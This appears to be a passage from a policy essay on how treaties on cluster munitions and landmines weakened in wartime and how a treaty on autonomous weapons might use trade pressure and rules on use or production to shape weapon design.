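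Much of this influence did not last. The Pentagon abandoned its 2018 deadline in 2017. In 2023 the United States began sending older cluster munitions to Ukraine, where Russian forces were using them heavily, and in 2024 it approved sending anti-personnel mines too. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in 2025. The treaties seem to have changed what governments outside them bought, made and were willing to be seen using in fairly calm times, but they restrained those governments much less once a large war made the weapons useful again.

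Autonomous weapons are harder to restrict through this kind of pressure. Mines and unexploded submunitions leave physical evidence that anyone can photograph, but campaigners cannot easily shame a government for autonomy they cannot see. Autonomous weapons also have greater military value, because most armies had substitutes for cluster munitions but have few for a drone that keeps working under jamming.

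A treaty could still affect weapons design through trade. If it required many buyers to keep a person in control, manufacturers in Türkiye, Israel and the United States would have a commercial reason to build in search limits, logs and a means of deactivation. Parties could also refuse to supply components for weapons that lacked these features. Such pressure would have less effect on functions that depend on software, because a manufacturer could sell one version abroad and give its own army another.

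The worry about hostile neighbours depends on what the treaty forbids. Drafters could copy Article 7 of the CCW and make rules on use apply only between parties. Japan, for example, would then have to follow them when fighting another party but not when fighting North Korea. A ban on production could not be limited in this way, because a state that may not build a weapon will not have it when a non-party attacks. States with hostile neighbours would therefore find it easier to join a treaty that regulated use, although a ban on production would do more to keep the weapons away from armed groups.
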